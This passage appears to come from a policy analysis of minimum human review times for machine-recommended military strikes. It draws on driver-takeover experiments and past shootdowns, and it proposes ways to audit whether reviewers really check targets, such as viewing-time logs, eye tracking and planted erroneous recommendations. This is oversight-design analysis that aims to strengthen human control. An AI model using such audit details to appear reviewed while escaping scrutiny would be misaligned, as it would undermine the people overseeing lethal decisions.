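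The closest match for the three-second limit is a pilot test in which seven people pressed a key when they would have felt safe taking over. The shortest time anyone took was three seconds, which was that person's own estimate of being ready, not a measured limit of human awareness. Twelve seconds was generally enough. In the main experiment, people who had watched for three seconds put cars in the right lanes about as well as those who had watched for longer.

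Other driving experiments point to different numbers:

- Lu and colleagues describe a simulator test in which few drivers with two seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better.
- They also report the result of Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, whose drivers needed at least eight seconds to notice a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as someone already driving.
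- Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain awareness.
- When nothing was urgent, drivers took anywhere from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control, according to a study by Eriksson and Stanton that Claims Journal (2017) reported.

The first of these is the best support for five seconds. The others suggest that many people would need longer, and the wide range in the last is a reason not to design for the average person.

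An air defence officer could need less time than a driver, because the officer can read a track's speed as a number instead of judging it by eye. But the officer also has to work out what the object is and whether the rules allow an attack, which could take longer, whereas a driver already knows that the objects nearby are cars. Lu and colleagues also warn that their figures may be too low, because participants were alert, knew what the test would involve and did not have to act. They refuse to recommend a general minimum for drivers because the time needed depends so much on how complex the traffic is.

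The ten-second limit does not apply to a minimum review time. In the checkpoint experiment, ten seconds was the age of the data on the map, and nobody had to wait that long before firing. Bryant and Smith call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary" and did not analyse how long people took to respond. An officer who waits while the radar keeps updating gets newer information, so the result would matter only if the screen froze during the wait.

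Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites the Tornado shootdown and says the operator had less than ten seconds, but Bode and Watts put the time at about a minute. If Bode and Watts are right, the crew had far more than five seconds and still accepted the wrong label.

Five seconds is therefore a reasonable guess at a very low minimum. The driving experiments suggest that two seconds is too little, but they don't show that five is enough for judgement.

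### What would five seconds change?

A five-second minimum review would change very little in most offensive targeting. The 20-second reviews that a source described in Gaza would already meet it, at four times the required length. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that five seconds is a floor and that commanders can demand more, but a force in a hurry may treat the legal minimum as the normal time. For a fixed building, requiring at least ten minutes of review and a recent image would prevent more mistakes, with almost no military disadvantage.

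The exclusion for incoming munitions also depends on correctly identifying them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the Gettysburg's captain and the operator in Tehran all apparently thought they were firing at missiles. If the exclusion applied whenever the crew or computer classified a target as a munition, it would have covered all three shootdowns. The Vincennes crew thought they were firing at a crewed fighter, so a minimum review time could have applied to them, but they already had minutes to decide.

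If ten recommendations arrive at once and each starts its own five-second timer, all ten timers end together and the operator has had an average of half a second for each. To guarantee five seconds of attention per target, the software would have to show the operator the targets one at a time. The last attack would then wait 50 seconds, unless more people shared the work.

An operator can also decide in the first second of a five-second minimum and spend the rest waiting for the button to unlock. A system could require some action in that time, such as opening an image or choosing the main reason for the attack. Operators can learn to do this without thinking too, but the action is harder to complete by accident. Even paying attention may not be enough, since people in the face-matching experiment were still less accurate than the machine when they had ten seconds to look.

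The military objection to a minimum review time is that an enemy may not wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia used weapons that attack at machine speed, but answers that American systems already work with communication delays and that commanders could waive the rule. The size of the disadvantage depends on the fight. A boat moving at 20 m/s travels only 100 metres in five seconds. But if two armed drones find each other at the same moment and only one has to wait, the other shoots first. If that shot hits half the time, the side that waits loses half of these encounters before it can fire.

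Waivers could deal with such fights, but a commander might defeat the rule's purpose by waiving it for a whole campaign on the first day. With notification, Congress would at least learn how often this happened, which is more than the current directive provides. Congress could also limit each waiver to one type of weapon and a few days.

### How could outsiders tell whether review is real?

Logs of viewing time can reveal a bad review more easily than they can confirm a good one. Nobody can read a file in two seconds, but a file left open for ten minutes may not have been read either. Patterns across many decisions are more informative. If most approvals come within half a second after a five-second timer ends, reviewers are probably just waiting for the timer. They are more likely to be checking if their times vary with the difficulty of the target.

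Eye tracking could show whether the reviewer looked at the evidence, although a person can look at a number without taking it in. In the later TADMUS experiment, Johnston and colleagues recorded 250 times a second where one officer on each team was looking, and used pupil width to estimate mental effort. But Lu and colleagues could use the eye data of only 21 of their 34 participants, because of problems such as glasses and failed calibration.

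Rejection rates are hard to interpret alone, because a reviewer who rejects nothing may be careless or may have a very accurate machine. Supervisors can tell which by planting recommendations they know to be wrong among the real ones and counting how many of them the reviewer rejects. This measures the catch rate, which, as shown earlier, determines whether review reduces errors at all.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of the mistakes that got through:

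real errors missed ≈ real errors caught ÷ catch rate − real errors caught

Suppose reviewers caught 30 real errors and 60 per cent of the planted ones. The machine then probably made about 50 real errors, of which the reviewers missed about 20. The table shows how the number of planted errors affects the precision of this estimate.

| Planted errors | Caught | Likely range of the catch rate | Real errors missed |
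|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% | 7 to 53 |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% | 13 to 30 |

Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if those errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A hospital labelled as a barracks is easy to catch if the picture shows a red cross on the roof, but much harder if the only clue is the date of the image. Auditors would also have to check a sample of the rejected targets, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

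Planted errors create their own risk, because a reviewer could approve one and cause a strike. The software would have to block that approval before it reached a weapon, and testers would have to prove that the block worked. During a real attack, a false track could distract a ship's crew from a real missile, so the crew should be tested in drills. A headquarters reviewing lists of buildings could run the test every day, because a few extra files take little time to check.

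Some outside checks are possible despite secrecy. An inspector general or a congressional committee could receive the catch rates, viewing times and number of waivers without learning the targets' names or locations. The inspector would also have to choose the planted errors, because a force that chose its own could raise its catch rate by making them easy to spot.
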